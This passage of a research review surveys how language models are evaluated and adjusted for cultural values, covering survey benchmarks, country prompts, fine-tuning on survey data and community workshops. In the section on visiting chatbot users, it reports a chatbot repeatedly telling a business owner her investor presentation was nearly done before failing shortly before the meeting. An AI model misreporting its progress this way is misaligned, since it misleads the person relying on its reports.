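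Khan and colleagues' cover letter task comes closer to testing conduct than a survey does, because the model has to favour one applicant over another. The models' preferences depended on the form of the task, as their survey answers had. The researchers didn't check whether a model that endorsed individualism in a questionnaire also preferred the individualist applicant.

*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) ranks the values that models prioritize when they act as agents, carrying out tasks with tools. It uses categories from established psychological questionnaires, including Hofstede's. On Hofstede's categories, two Claude models put the same value first, and two Gemini models both put a different one first. This suggests that a developer's training influences what its agents do. Researchers would need to compare each ranking with the same model's answers to the questionnaire to learn whether agents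 act on the values they state.

An inexpensive experiment could test whether a model's answers to value surveys predict what it does. Researchers could ask a model in ten differently worded questions whether teamwork matters more than individual achievement, then have it choose between applicants, write a reference and divide a bonus among a sales team. If its answers predicted its choices better than the wording of the tasks did, there would be some reason to trust value surveys of models.

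### The case for fixed tests

Static tests are quick and cheap to run. One person can put all of NormAd's stories to a new model, and someone in another country can repeat the test exactly. A company can rerun such tests every time it updates a model, or even every night, which would be impractical with ethnographic fieldwork. OpenAI has built its own set of questions about Indian culture, called IndQA.

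Fixed tests are also good at exposing large gaps. Reordering the answer options would not explain a difference between 79% on questions about the United States and 12% on questions about Ethiopia. A developer who saw those figures would know where to look first, even without knowing how much of the problem was the model's Amharic and how much was its knowledge of Ethiopia.

Repeatability also makes faults easier to find. Singh and colleagues could trace the problems with NormAd because its stories, labels and prompts were public and stayed the same. An evaluation based on one expert's impression of a few conversations might have worse faults that nobody could trace. Some of the problems that Khan and colleagues found are also easy to remedy. Researchers can ask every question with the options in several orders, include a neutral option, and report how much the answers vary.

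These remedies make a test more stable but don't improve its questions. Whether a question is good depends on what culture is like, and the experiments support some of the anthropologists' and sociologists' claims about culture more than others.

These experiments give good support to the claim that people within a group differ. In BLEnD, the most popular answer to a question got an average of 3.2 votes from five annotators, all from the same place. The CulturalBench team started with more than 3,000 questions and kept the 1,696 on which at least four of five annotators agreed. Its answer key therefore shows little disagreement partly because the team removed the questions that people disagreed on. Some of the rejected questions were presumably bad. Others concerned customs that only part of a country knows, as the team realised when annotators elsewhere in the United Kingdom couldn't answer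 questions about Wales. The team sent some of those questions to people from the right group, but could do this only for the United Kingdom and the United States.

The survey data in ChronoCulture also support the claim that culture changes, at least where culture means stated attitudes. The models' estimates lag behind these changes. The data don't cover customs such as what to give at a wedding.

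These experiments barely test the claim that culture depends on the situation. NormAd varies how much information about a rule the model gets, but keeps the story the same. A test of the claim would keep the country and the dish of rice the same and change the host from a future mother-in-law to a sister. AlKhamissi and colleagues list BLEnD among the benchmarks that treat culture as something people do in context, but its questions specify a place and rarely an occasion. Khan and colleagues' results don't test the claim either, because a model that changes its answer when the options are reversed is not responding to a social situation.

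None of the experiments tests the parts of culture that people leave unspoken. For example, a Singaporean could easily tell the CulturalBench team that a packet of tissues reserves a seat, but she might find it harder to say how long the packet can stay there before a stranger can politely move it.

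## Experiments that put social science ideas into models

Besides testing models with questionnaires and quizzes, researchers have tried to change how models behave by rewording their instructions or training them further, often with ideas or data from social science. In their review, Chakraborty and colleagues found more than 70 papers that proposed a method based on prompting, which means choosing the wording of what a model is asked. Among papers on training models, the most common approach was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Only 13 papers proposed a system in which a person took part.

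Whether any of this improves models depends on the measure. If a team trains a model on answers to the World Values Survey and then scores it on the same survey, a higher score shows that the model has learned to imitate survey answers. Abu-Lughod might object that this is the wrong thing for a model to learn.

### Telling a model where it comes from

The simplest method is to name a country in the prompt. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) tested this on OpenAI's models, with updated results covering five released between 2020 and 2024. They used the ten survey questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's map of the world's values. Each model answered first as "an average human being" and then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The team placed the answers on the map and measured their distance from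 each country's actual position.

When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan's, at 4.10. Naming the country cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, and Jordan's fell to 0.36. For the three newest models, naming the country brought answers closer for 71% to 81% of the countries, but for the rest it didn't help or made the match worse. GPT-4o's distance from Finland, for example, rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

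Tao and colleagues used a questionnaire and its map from social science to score the model's answers. The only thing the prompt takes from social science is the assumption that a country is a good proxy for culture. Each country is a single point on the map, so disagreement among Jordanians, for example, can't affect the score. The team averaged over ten ways of describing the respondent, which guards against some of the instability that Khan and colleagues later found in survey scores. They also warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in everyday use.

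### Asking a model to think like an anthropologist

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) went further. One of its four authors, Mai AlKhamissi, was an anthropologist at Princeton, so a social scientist helped design the study.

The team selected 303 World Values Survey respondents each from Egypt and the United States, matched by age, sex, social class, education and marital status. A model received a description of one person and answered 30 questions as that person would. The team left out any question that the matched Egyptian and American had answered identically, so a model could do well only by telling the two apart. This test is more demanding than matching a national average, and it accounts for differences within a country.

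Four models matched Americans better than Egyptians, and people with more education or from higher social classes better than others. To improve this, the team wrote what they called an anthropological prompt. It asks the model to consider:

- that insiders and outsiders think about a question differently (anthropologists call these emic and etic perspectives)
- where the person comes from, what language they speak and who their relatives are
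- their values and personal experience
- their income and class
- that no culture is better than another
- their age and where they live

With this prompt in English, GPT-3.5 gave exactly the same answer as the Egyptian respondent 28.4% of the time, up from 24.4% with the ordinary prompt. With partial credit for near misses, its score rose from 48.3% to 51.0%. The scores rose even though this prompt was used only once per question, while the ordinary prompt's answer was a majority vote over five. The match also improved for under-represented groups, which made the scores more even across classes and levels of education.

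The anthropological content may not have caused the gain, because the anthropological prompt also let the model reason before answering, while the ordinary prompt told it to reply with only the number of an option. A prompt that invited reasoning without mentioning anthropology would have been a useful comparison. Asking the ordinary questions in Arabic raised GPT-3.5's exact matches slightly more than the anthropological prompt did, from 23.4% to 28.6%.

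The prompt mostly borrows a few concepts from ethnography, although AlKhamissi and colleagues describe it as a digital adaptation of ethnographic fieldwork. It gives the model no new information about Egyptians, whereas an ethnographer in Aswan learns from the people there. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026), which uses the prompt as a comparison method, reproduces its text. Near the end, the prompt states that others will read the answer and instructs the model to convince them it reflects the persona's perspective. Readers who don't know Egypt may well find a stereotype most convincing.

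### Lily and Abdul

Prompts leave the model itself unchanged, whereas *CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) aimed to train models on conversations between people from different cultures, with GPT-3.5 playing both sides. In one conversation, an English-speaking character called Lily asks Abdul, who represents Arabic culture, a World Values Survey question about making one's parents proud as a main goal in life. The prompt includes Arab respondents' answer and tells Abdul to keep to it, because he contradicted it without that instruction.

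GPT-4 then extracted opinions from the conversations, such as "The Arabian equates their parents' happiness and satisfaction to their own success". From 4,100 survey questions and answers, the team produced 41,000 training examples and trained a separate model for each of eight cultures. The opinions came from surveys, and the idea that disagreement makes people think harder came from psychology. But Abdul can't really disagree with Lily if the prompt has fixed his opinion in advance. The training examples are also generalisations of the kind Zhou and colleagues call stereotypes, although no person made these statements. *Don't Box Me In* (2026) criticises such methods for treating culture as a static attribute.

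Li and colleagues divide cultures by language, so Moroccans and Jordanians share one model. They acknowledge that language is only part of culture, but defend their choice with three arguments. First, scholars such as the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai describe cultural boundaries as fluid, so language is as reasonable a boundary as region or religion. Second, other NLP researchers also divide cultures by language. Third, most test sets are sorted by language, so there would be nothing to test a Moroccan model on. The first argument draws an odd conclusion from social science, since fluid boundaries are a reason to distrust any single dividing line. The third fairly describes what a small team can do.

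The team measured success in three ways. The trained models came closer than GPT-4 to Hofstede's published country scores on his questionnaire, but that is another survey of the kind the theorists dispute. The team also had 24 people learn about a culture by talking to either a trained model or GPT-4, then take Hofstede's questionnaire as an exam. Those who had used the trained models scored better and were more satisfied. Many complained that GPT-4 gave vague answers without a clear opinion. The evidence is weak because only two people per culture used each model. The exam may also measure how well a model teaches stereotypes, because someone with a firm idea of what "Arabs" think will do well when answers are marked against national averages.

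The third measure, which didn't depend on value surveys, was how well the models detected hate speech, spam and similar content in 41 datasets. They beat GPT-4 for five of the eight cultures. But some of these datasets have little to do with the culture in question. Three of the five Korean ones come from collections of English-language posts on Twitter and Reddit, and one of the two Chinese ones is about spam.

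### What models learn from survey answers

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, examined CulturePark's predecessor, CultureLLM, which trains models directly on World Values Survey answers and rewordings of them. They trained a separate version of a model for each of ten cultures and tested every version on offensive posts from all ten. If the training taught anything specific about Korea, for example, the Korean version should have done better than the others on Korean posts. They found no such pattern with Meta's Llama 3.1.

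Training on the surveys reduced the instruction-tuned Llama model's share of unusable replies from 21% to 11%. This suggests that models can learn to follow the test's instructions better without learning much about a culture. Some of CulturePark's gains could also come from following instructions better. The survey training also lowered the Llama model's average score on a test of factual knowledge from 45.4 to 42.8.

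The team then added NormAd's short stories about etiquette to the survey answers. They measured the effect with a distinctiveness score. For each culture, the score divides the result of that culture's own version by the best result any version got on that culture's posts, then averages these ratios over the ten cultures. The stories raised the score from 0.76 to 0.89 for Llama, but by only 0.02 for two other models. Adding Wikipedia articles as well removed the gain.

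A high score doesn't show that the ten versions are distinct. If they were all identical, each would tie for the best result on every culture and the score would be a perfect 1. A low score does show that the versions are mixed up.

### Fewer opinions and sharper borders

Training a model on survey answers can make it match people's answers better while removing most of the disagreement among them. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, then asked the models to answer as 80 other people from each country. All six matched those people's answers better after training. But the average difference between the answers they gave for people from different countries fell from at least 17.5 on a scale of 100 to below 11. Among the real respondents, it was 37.9.

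Researchers usually score a model by how often its answers match those of individual people, which rewards giving the most common answer. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people choose A and 40 choose B, and nothing in their descriptions shows who chose which. A model that always answers A is right 60% of the time. A model that answers A for a random 60 people and B for the rest is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time on average, though it reproduces the split in the population's opinions much better.

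The trained models didn't always choose the majority's answer, either. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of the real respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. For one persona from Nigeria, training made the models' answers match the real ones less closely in every model family. Larger models trained on data from more people might flatten opinion less.

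Country prompts can also exaggerate differences between countries. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four models simulate 300 people per country using Tao and colleagues' prompt. The simulated countries differed from one another 1.8 to 5 times as much as the real ones did, which Chae and colleagues call caricature. When the prompt instead gave each simulated person a detailed personality and way of life, the differences were only 14% to 59% as large as the real ones. That method often did best on the usual measures of accuracy. Its designers drew the personal details without regard to country, which may explain some of the lost difference.

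Other recent results seem to contradict the finding of caricature. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), role-playing models moved towards the target country on Inglehart and Welzel's map but stopped short of it. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) likewise found that models' answers varied too little between societies. Asking in local languages increased the variation, but brought it closer to the real differences in only two of four models.

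Both kinds of result can be true at once. Imagine that Kenyans and Germans place themselves on a ten-point scale, with averages two points apart and a lot of overlap. If every simulated Kenyan answers 8 and every simulated German answers 7, the averages are only one point apart, but the two groups no longer overlap. Chae and colleagues' measure ignores the order of the options, so it would show a huge difference. A chatbot with this fault would be wrong about most individuals, even if its estimate of the average was roughly right. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) therefore treats country prompts as something to study, not as a general way to represent cultures.

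### Four drafts that say the same thing

Many developers train chatbots on people's choices between draft answers. Survey researchers have long known that the options offered affect what people appear to want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Meta, applied this to chatbots.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, such as help with writing or travel, they chose among four answers. One was a standard answer from Llama. The team had prepared the other three, one balanced and two leaning in opposite directions, for instance towards religious tradition or towards secular reasoning. People's preferences differed widely within every country, but 21 language models answering in English almost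 always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The range of the models' answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

This uniformity limits what developers can learn. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that mentions their faith, but they can't choose one if all the drafts are secular. Developers normally generate drafts independently. If a model writes a religious reply 4% of the time, the chance that four independent drafts include at least one is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. In the study, about 15% of sets on average contained a draft with traditional values.

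The team's remedy, which they call negatively correlated sampling, is to make each draft less likely to resemble the others in its set. They asked one model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional draft rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one that stressed economic or physical security rose from 30% to 53%. Models fine-tuned on these sets learned to favour whichever values the team chose, while models fine-tuned on ordinary drafts hardly changed. One model prompted this way was a better source of drafts than 21 models sampled independently.

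The team used the method to build a dataset called Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so other researchers can see where annotators disagreed, not just which response the majority chose.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues borrowed more than the other teams from survey research, including its sampling methods and its lesson about the options people are offered. They also scored the drafts and the trained models on Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions, which come from the disputed survey. This matters little for the main finding, because if ordinary drafts don't cover even two very broad differences in values, they are unlikely to cover finer ones. The training experiments are less direct evidence, because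 GPT-4o chose the preferred answers and then judged the results.

The remedy also depends on which values a model includes when it writes diverse drafts. For the uncle in Medan, four drafts might recommend generosity, thrift, prayer and frankness, without any suggesting that he ask his older sister. Annotators from his family could explain what was missing if the form had room for it. In Community Alignment, 44% of the comparisons include a written explanation of the choice.

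### Scores from somewhere else

Two experiments from 2026 either avoid scoring a model on the survey used to train it or avoid value surveys altogether. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) took the survey answers of 100 people from each of 20 countries and had language models turn them into about 500,000 everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the person's answers and one that didn't. They used the social psychologist Milton Rokeach's classification of beliefs to keep only questions about what people ought to do.

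They then trained a separate version of Llama for each of five countries and scored it against GLOBE, a different study of more than 17,300 middle managers. The training reduced the error by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. GLOBE is independent of the training data, but like Hofstede's work it gives each society an average score on a few dimensions, so the result wouldn't persuade someone who rejects such averages.

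Agarwal and colleagues also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare replies, who judged those from the PLURAL models more representative of their country's values. This is better evidence because people from the country did the judging. But the team asked which reply was more "typical" of the country, and a stereotyped reply could count as typical. The team also showed participants only the dilemmas on which the models' scores differed most, and did not ask whether the advice would have helped them.

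The study also found that a simple program could use all of a person's survey answers to tell which of five countries they came from 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many small differences together are a good clue to where someone lives, even though their country is a poor guide to any single answer.

Of these experiments, *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) comes closest to the idea of culture as something people do. It starts from the claim that much of culture is tacit and that people learn it by dealing with one another. In the simulation, a small model has to get something from a character played by a larger model, and can succeed only by following a local norm that the character never explains. The 1,264 scenes are set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. After each meeting, the larger model,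 acting as judge, gives the small model a reputation score of −1, 0 or 1. In one version, the small model then writes down the norms it has inferred and receives these notes at later meetings.

Models with a memory generally got better at following norms over repeated meetings in five languages, and some of what they learned carried over to unfamiliar scenes. Updating the memory after each meeting worked better over time than updating it after every remark. In the main experiment, the model met the same scene three times and always received its notes on that scene, so part of the improvement came from repeating the scene.

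The scoring doesn't use a value survey, but the norms come from existing collections, one of them based on the Cultural Atlas, the website NormAd was built from. Somebody had therefore already put every norm in the simulation into words. A note such as "present business cards with both hands" is also what Lizardo calls declarative culture, even if the model inferred it on its own. Unlike real hosts, the simulation gives the guest a score at the end of a visit.

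Liu, Reichart and Korhonen checked for stereotypes by having people from the five cultures review 100 scenes. The reviewers judged 96% plausible and acceptable and 90% free of stereotyping. Most of the scenes they objected to concerned the roles of Japanese women. The models' own notes need the same check, because a model that meets two reserved hosts in Kyoto could easily write down that Japanese people are reserved and then treat the third host as reserved.

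## Evaluation through fieldwork and group discussion with communities

Researchers who write quizzes and questionnaires choose the possible answers in advance. A few teams instead show people what a model has produced about them, or visit people who use chatbots, and only then decide what counts as a fault. Two of the most detailed studies of this kind are about generated images, so they don't directly show how language models handle culture.

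### A dusty street in Peshawar

For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) recruited 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Nearly half were academics, and nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields. Each person joined two 90-minute video discussions with others from the same country. In the first, they discussed good and bad depictions of their cultures in the media. They then suggested prompts for image generators, and in the second they discussed the resulting images.

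One prompt was "People spending their day in Peshawar". A Pakistani participant had hoped to see the city's markets, old frescoes and carved woodwork, but the picture showed a dusty street with a few rickshaws. Someone checking the picture for errors might well have passed it, because Peshawar does have dusty streets and rickshaws. The participant objected to what was missing and to yet another picture of South Asia as poor.

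Participants noticed different problems depending on their nationality and caste. Pakistanis and Bangladeshis complained that the models treated India as the standard for all of South Asia. For example, a prompt about Bangladesh's war of independence produced images of men in turbans, who looked to one participant like Indian soldiers. The Indian groups raised this less forcefully. When a model drew a family of Dalits, who are at the bottom of the Indian caste hierarchy, celebrating the festival of Diwali, a Dalit academic saw upper-caste customs. An average rating from the whole group could easily have hidden her objection.

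Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, held four-hour workshops with 37 people from Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Participants first commented on images alone, then discussed them together. The paper borrows Geertz's idea of thick description and sorts the comments into five kinds:

- Incorrectness: a landmark such as Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has the wrong shape.
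- Missingness: something people expect is absent, such as beaches in pictures of Sri Lanka.
- Specificity: a detail belongs to somebody else, such as Arab-style dress in a picture of Pakistan.
- Coherence: things don't belong together, such as people boating at a Sikh temple.
- Connotation: the picture suggests something unwelcome. When every Pakistani man had a beard, participants saw a Western stereotype.

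Usually, only incorrectness can be judged against a clear right answer. One Sri Lankan participant rated a picture of a New Year celebration two out of five. A developer couldn't have learned from the score alone that the mother looked European, that a boy seemed to be wearing a sari, or that another participant thought the lanterns were Chinese.

The workshops also touched on all four claims about culture that are hard to test with quizzes. A Pakistani woman said she wouldn't expect to see crop tops in a picture of a bazaar, "even though that is very me". Two people from northern Pakistan celebrated the festival of Nauroz quite differently, and a third person had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. An Indian woman said her mother used to cover her head but that village women no longer did. Several people could say only that a picture had the wrong "vibe".

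The last case is especially useful because these people recognised a fault without being able to state the rule it broke, and a quiz writer would need to state that rule. But the workshops only collect what people say, so they can't show how often women actually change their clothes to go to the bazaar.

Participants also disagreed about what they wanted. In Pakistan they debated whether pictures of their cities should be clean and flattering or should show the electricity poles. One said that an ambassador would want the flattering version, while the group wanted the poles and the stray cats. A majority vote wouldn't settle this, since a tourist brochure and a news report need different pictures.

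### Thirty-eight rules for a chatbot

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) used group discussion to draw up rules for how chatbots should behave. They recruited 44 people in the United States for eight online groups, two each of women and of Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Experts on hateful speech suggested themes, and a language model wrote sample conversations. The researchers picked conversations that were neither plainly harmless nor very offensive. Participants rated each conversation alone, discussed it, and rated it again.

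In one sample, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot first says the user is probably eligible. When the user mentions having worked for five years as a software engineer, it replies that they no longer count as underprivileged. One participant worried that this would discourage someone for whom the cost mattered a great deal. Another wanted the chatbot to say that it couldn't tell, and to refer the user to someone who could. The reply contains no insult, so it would probably have passed a test for offensive language.

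Two researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, which outside experts checked against what participants had said. The team then compared these with published rules for three chatbots: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's Sparrow. They gave each rule one or more labels. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the labels on the community rules and for none of those on Claude's or Llama 2's. Harmlessness accounted for 11% of the labels on the community rules, 30% on Claude's and 73% on Llama 2's. (Anthropic has since rewritten Claude's document.)

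Bergman and colleagues suggest that people from groups that others often ignore or disbelieve may care more about fair and careful answers. That is plausible, but the choice of conversations probably matters too. Participants spent their time on sample conversations about how chatbots treat minorities, so impartiality was bound to come up, but the long-term dangers of AI, which Claude's rules mention, might not.

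General rules also lose some of the context that made the discussions useful. Three groups had objected to chatbots making assumptions, and the researchers merged their comments into a rule against assuming anything about users' identity, preferences or intentions that the users haven't stated. The rule would have helped the applicant to Berkeley, but it would also forbid reasonable assumptions, such as that a man who writes in Indonesian about a Batak wedding wants the sum in rupiah.

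### Stereotypes missing from earlier lists

Discussion groups are too small to collect thousands of examples. For *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement*, Dev, Goyal and colleagues (2023) instead gave an open-ended survey to students at public universities in four regions of India. They asked each student to write down five to fifteen stereotypes they knew of, naming the group and the trait. The 655 usable responses produced SPICE, a dataset of more than 2,000 stereotypes.

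For earlier datasets about India, researchers listed groups and traits themselves or took suggestions from a language model, then asked people to confirm or reject them. People had no way to add a stereotype that wasn't on the list. Two such datasets together covered 27 identity terms, and SPICE added about 500. SPICE also includes stereotypes about combinations of identities, for example that Muslim women are oppressed or that Brahmin women are beautiful.

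Dev and colleagues tested whether the additions mattered. They had four language models classify whether one sentence followed from another, using pairs such as "The Punjabi person bought a cake" and "The alcoholic person bought a cake". The second doesn't follow from the first, so a model that classifies it as following is relying on a stereotype. With the earlier regional stereotypes, the models made this error on 6% to 9% of the pairs. Adding the stereotypes from SPICE raised this to between 11% and 16%, so the older lists had missed some of the models' stronger biases. All four are small models from before ChatGPT, so the figures don't apply to current chatbots.

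SPICE presents its entries as stereotypes, so Zhou and colleagues' objection to datasets that record stereotypes as cultural facts doesn't apply to it. SPICE also records how many people submitted each entry and which regions they came from. For instance, only respondents in western India linked Gujaratis with business.

The survey also had gaps. More than nine in ten respondents were aged 18 to 24, and all respondents had to write in English. The researchers didn't survey the North East, so its people appear in the data only as others describe them, for example as "Chinese".

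### Health questions in three Indian languages

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) turned community advice into a test of chatbots. They interviewed five Indian health organisations, most of which already ran chatbots, about what people ask and what a good answer looks like. Fifteen paid data workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One question was about what to do when the older women at home say a baby should breastfeed immediately after birth but the hospital doctors prevent it. To answer it, a chatbot has to deal with the family as well as the medicine.

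Many of the questions have no single right answer, so the team did not write reference answers. Instead, 23 data workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated replies from three language models and recorded spoken explanations. Two language models also rated the replies. The two models' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

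This seems to conflict with CultureConverse, where an automatic judge usually came close to the human average. Both results could be right if people give nearly all replies scores close to the top of the scale. A judge that always gives top marks will then usually be within a point of people's scores, but it can't tell a good reply from a poor one. The automatic judges in the health study did give nearly everything high marks. The figure of 0.13 is also hard to interpret without knowing how well two people would agree about the same reply.

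The human ratings have a different weakness, which is that the raters judged accuracy from general knowledge. A reply about dengue fever and papaya leaves can sound right to everyone in a town and still be wrong. The raters were better able to judge whether advice was clear and practical.

### Visiting people who use chatbots

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied how 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore used chatbots for their own purposes, which none of the studies above did. Nearly all were daily users. In 2025, participants recorded short videos about their use, and researchers interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours. Beacock and colleagues call this ethnography, though it is closer to long interviews than to a year of living among people. In each city they also interviewed four participants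 together with a friend or relative, which could reveal differences between what people said about their habits and what others saw.

Errors rarely made people use chatbots less. An American business owner, whom the paper calls Rhonda, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had helped her leave a religious cult. If people react the same way to bad advice about weddings, a company can't rely on a drop in use to detect it. However, the researchers recruited people who still used chatbots every day, so the study probably missed anyone who had given up after a mistake.

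The visits also showed why similar people might want different things from the same chatbot. People with unstable lives and little support tended to use it for more personal matters. One woman in New York said her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". A teacher in Singapore with many friends used it mainly for work and saw no point in an emotional connection. The researchers attribute these differences to how stable people's lives are and how sure they are of themselves, neither of which depends on nationality. Culture appears in some details, such as a German lawyer's fear that colleagues who prized learned skills would think her lazy.

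Singapore was the only site outside North America and Europe. Larger studies of chat records have begun to cover other places. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examines conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and notes that nobody had documented, conversation by conversation, what people there use a general chatbot for. Such records can show that a man asked about a wedding envelope, but probably not whether he read the answer aloud to his sister or how she reacted.

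### Cost, size and repeatability

| Study | People | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qadri and colleagues, 2023 | 36 | Two discussions of images | Three kinds of failure |
| Qadri and colleagues, 2025 | 37 | One workshop on images | Five kinds of judgement |
| Bergman and colleagues | 44 | One discussion of chatbot replies | 38 rules |
| Dev and colleagues | 655 | Open-ended survey | Over 2,000 stereotypes |
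| Hamna and colleagues | 26, plus five organisations | Interviews, then writing and rating | 810 new questions, with ratings of replies |
| Beacock and colleagues | 51 | Diaries and interviews | An account of why people keep using chatbots |

Paying participants needn't cost a developer much. People in the 2023 image study each received the local equivalent of $300, or $10,800 in all, and those in STELA each received $150, or $6,600 in all. The Indian data workers earned 10 rupees for each health question, so all 810 questions cost about 8,100 rupees, or less than $100. These sums exclude the larger expense of paying researchers to recruit participants, run sessions and read transcripts.

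A good benchmark also takes many people to build. BLEnD, for example, needed annotators in 16 places. But a developer can then reuse the same questions on every new model at little cost, whereas a discussion group has to meet again to judge each one. Discussions also cover less material. STELA's eight sessions dealt with at most 80 sample conversations, while NormAd has 2,615 stories.

A second team could follow the same procedure and hear different complaints, because the people and the conversation would be different. Bergman and colleagues accept this, and expect other researchers to be able to check the broad concerns but not to reproduce every remark. This is enough for finding possible problems with a model, but a developer who wants to know whether version five is better than version four needs a more repeatable method.

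Group discussion and fixed tests work well in sequence. A discussion can reveal that a model keeps depicting Peshawar as poor, and a fixed set of prompts can then measure how often it does so and whether a new version improves. Hamna and colleagues similarly used interviews to decide which questions to collect. Qadri and colleagues also want both kinds of evaluation, and would use fixed tests for matters such as the shape of a tower.

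### Can a small group speak for a culture?

Thirty-six people are too few to represent South Asia, and these studies didn't recruit at random. The 2023 study required fluent English and reports that its participants may largely reflect the urban upper classes. In the 2025 workshops, 31 of the 37 participants had studied at university and 30 were under 35. Gupta and Ferguson's objection to treating national boundaries as cultural boundaries also applies to recruiting by country.

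Qadri and colleagues reply that they weren't trying to generalise. They wanted to learn how people judge pictures of their own cultures, and they leave it to others to find out whether the five kinds of judgement are useful elsewhere. This is a good answer when the aim is to find faults. One Dalit academic is enough to establish that a picture shows the wrong Diwali customs, because others can check the picture.

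Small groups can still miss faults. Suppose one person in ten would notice a certain fault. A random group of eight has a 57% chance of including such a person (1 − 0.9⁸), and a random group of 36 has a 98% chance. If only one person in a hundred would notice it, the chance with 36 people falls to about 30%. Researchers can improve these odds by deliberately inviting people whose experience the others lack, instead of recruiting at random.

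The reply is much weaker when a group's views become rules for everyone. Twelve women can show that an answer about the wage gap overlooks women without children, but they can't show what women in general want a chatbot to say. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that their groups are small, that the rules have gaps, and that different communities may want incompatible things. A survey could test how widely people support each rule before a developer adopts it.

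### From a conversation to a training signal

Developers train models on large numbers of examples or comparisons, so they would have to convert group discussions into one of these forms before training on them. The studies offer several ways to do this. Annotators could use STELA's rules when they choose between answers, and a developer could have people rate images separately for coherence and connotation instead of giving one overall score. Dev and colleagues' pairs of groups and traits can already be used in an automatic test.

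A judgement that people can express only as a "vibe" can't be written as a rule, although annotators could still act on it when choosing between two drafts. Bergman and colleagues also point out that annotators will interpret the rules through their own backgrounds. If so, a developer may need people from the community to apply the rules as well as help write them.

It is still an open question whether any of this improves a model. Bergman and colleagues write that it "remains to be seen" whether communities' rules reduce harm better than developers' rules. Qadri and colleagues leave using their findings in model development to future work. None of the six studies traces a change in a released model to what its participants said.

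Company researchers took part in all of these studies. Everyone who wrote the two image studies worked at Google Research, as did four of the five people who wrote the stereotype study. Google DeepMind carried out STELA alone, Google visited chatbot users with a consultancy called Gemic, and Microsoft Research India worked on the health questions with two outside organisations. So people inside these companies knew the case for qualitative methods and had used them, but that doesn't show that the teams who train the companies' chatbots did the same.

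### Who gains from taking part

Bergman and colleagues call participation extractive when a company uses people's knowledge of their own lives to improve a product and gives them little in return. The usual remedies are to pay people properly and give them more control. Most of these studies paid participants, but the five Indian health organisations took part without pay. Hamna and colleagues kept the interviews short because the organisations had little time, and say they hope to build lasting relationships with communities.

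Paying participants doesn't give them a say over what the researchers ask or what the company builds. In the 2023 image study, the researchers chose which pictures to show, so they call their work "community-centered rather than participatory". They hope to plan future research and analyse the results with communities. This would give participants some control over the questions, but the company would still own the model.

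Some participants doubted that they wanted better models. One from Pakistan wondered whether it might be better to opt out, because so much material already favoured other people. Another, from India, discussed the models' failure to imitate kalamkari, a traditional style of decorated cloth. This person argued that the easier such work is to mass-produce, the easier it is to ignore the people who make it. Training the models to draw kalamkari correctly would therefore make that problem worse.

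## Anthropologists and sociologists among AI builders

Reference lists and finished papers seldom show why developers made their choices. A few social scientists have tried to find out by watching or interviewing people who build AI. The best-known studies date from the 1980s and early 1990s, when many AI programs followed rules that people had written by hand.

### Five copies from a photocopier

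In the early 1980s Xerox had a large photocopier with many functions, but customers could use only three or four of them. According to *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013), longer instructions risked overwhelming people, and someone reportedly proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first. Xerox instead attached a computer that it called an expert help system. Expert systems were programs that imitated a specialist. *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2006) explains that they were built on the assumption that expertise consists of statements about a subject and rules for using them.

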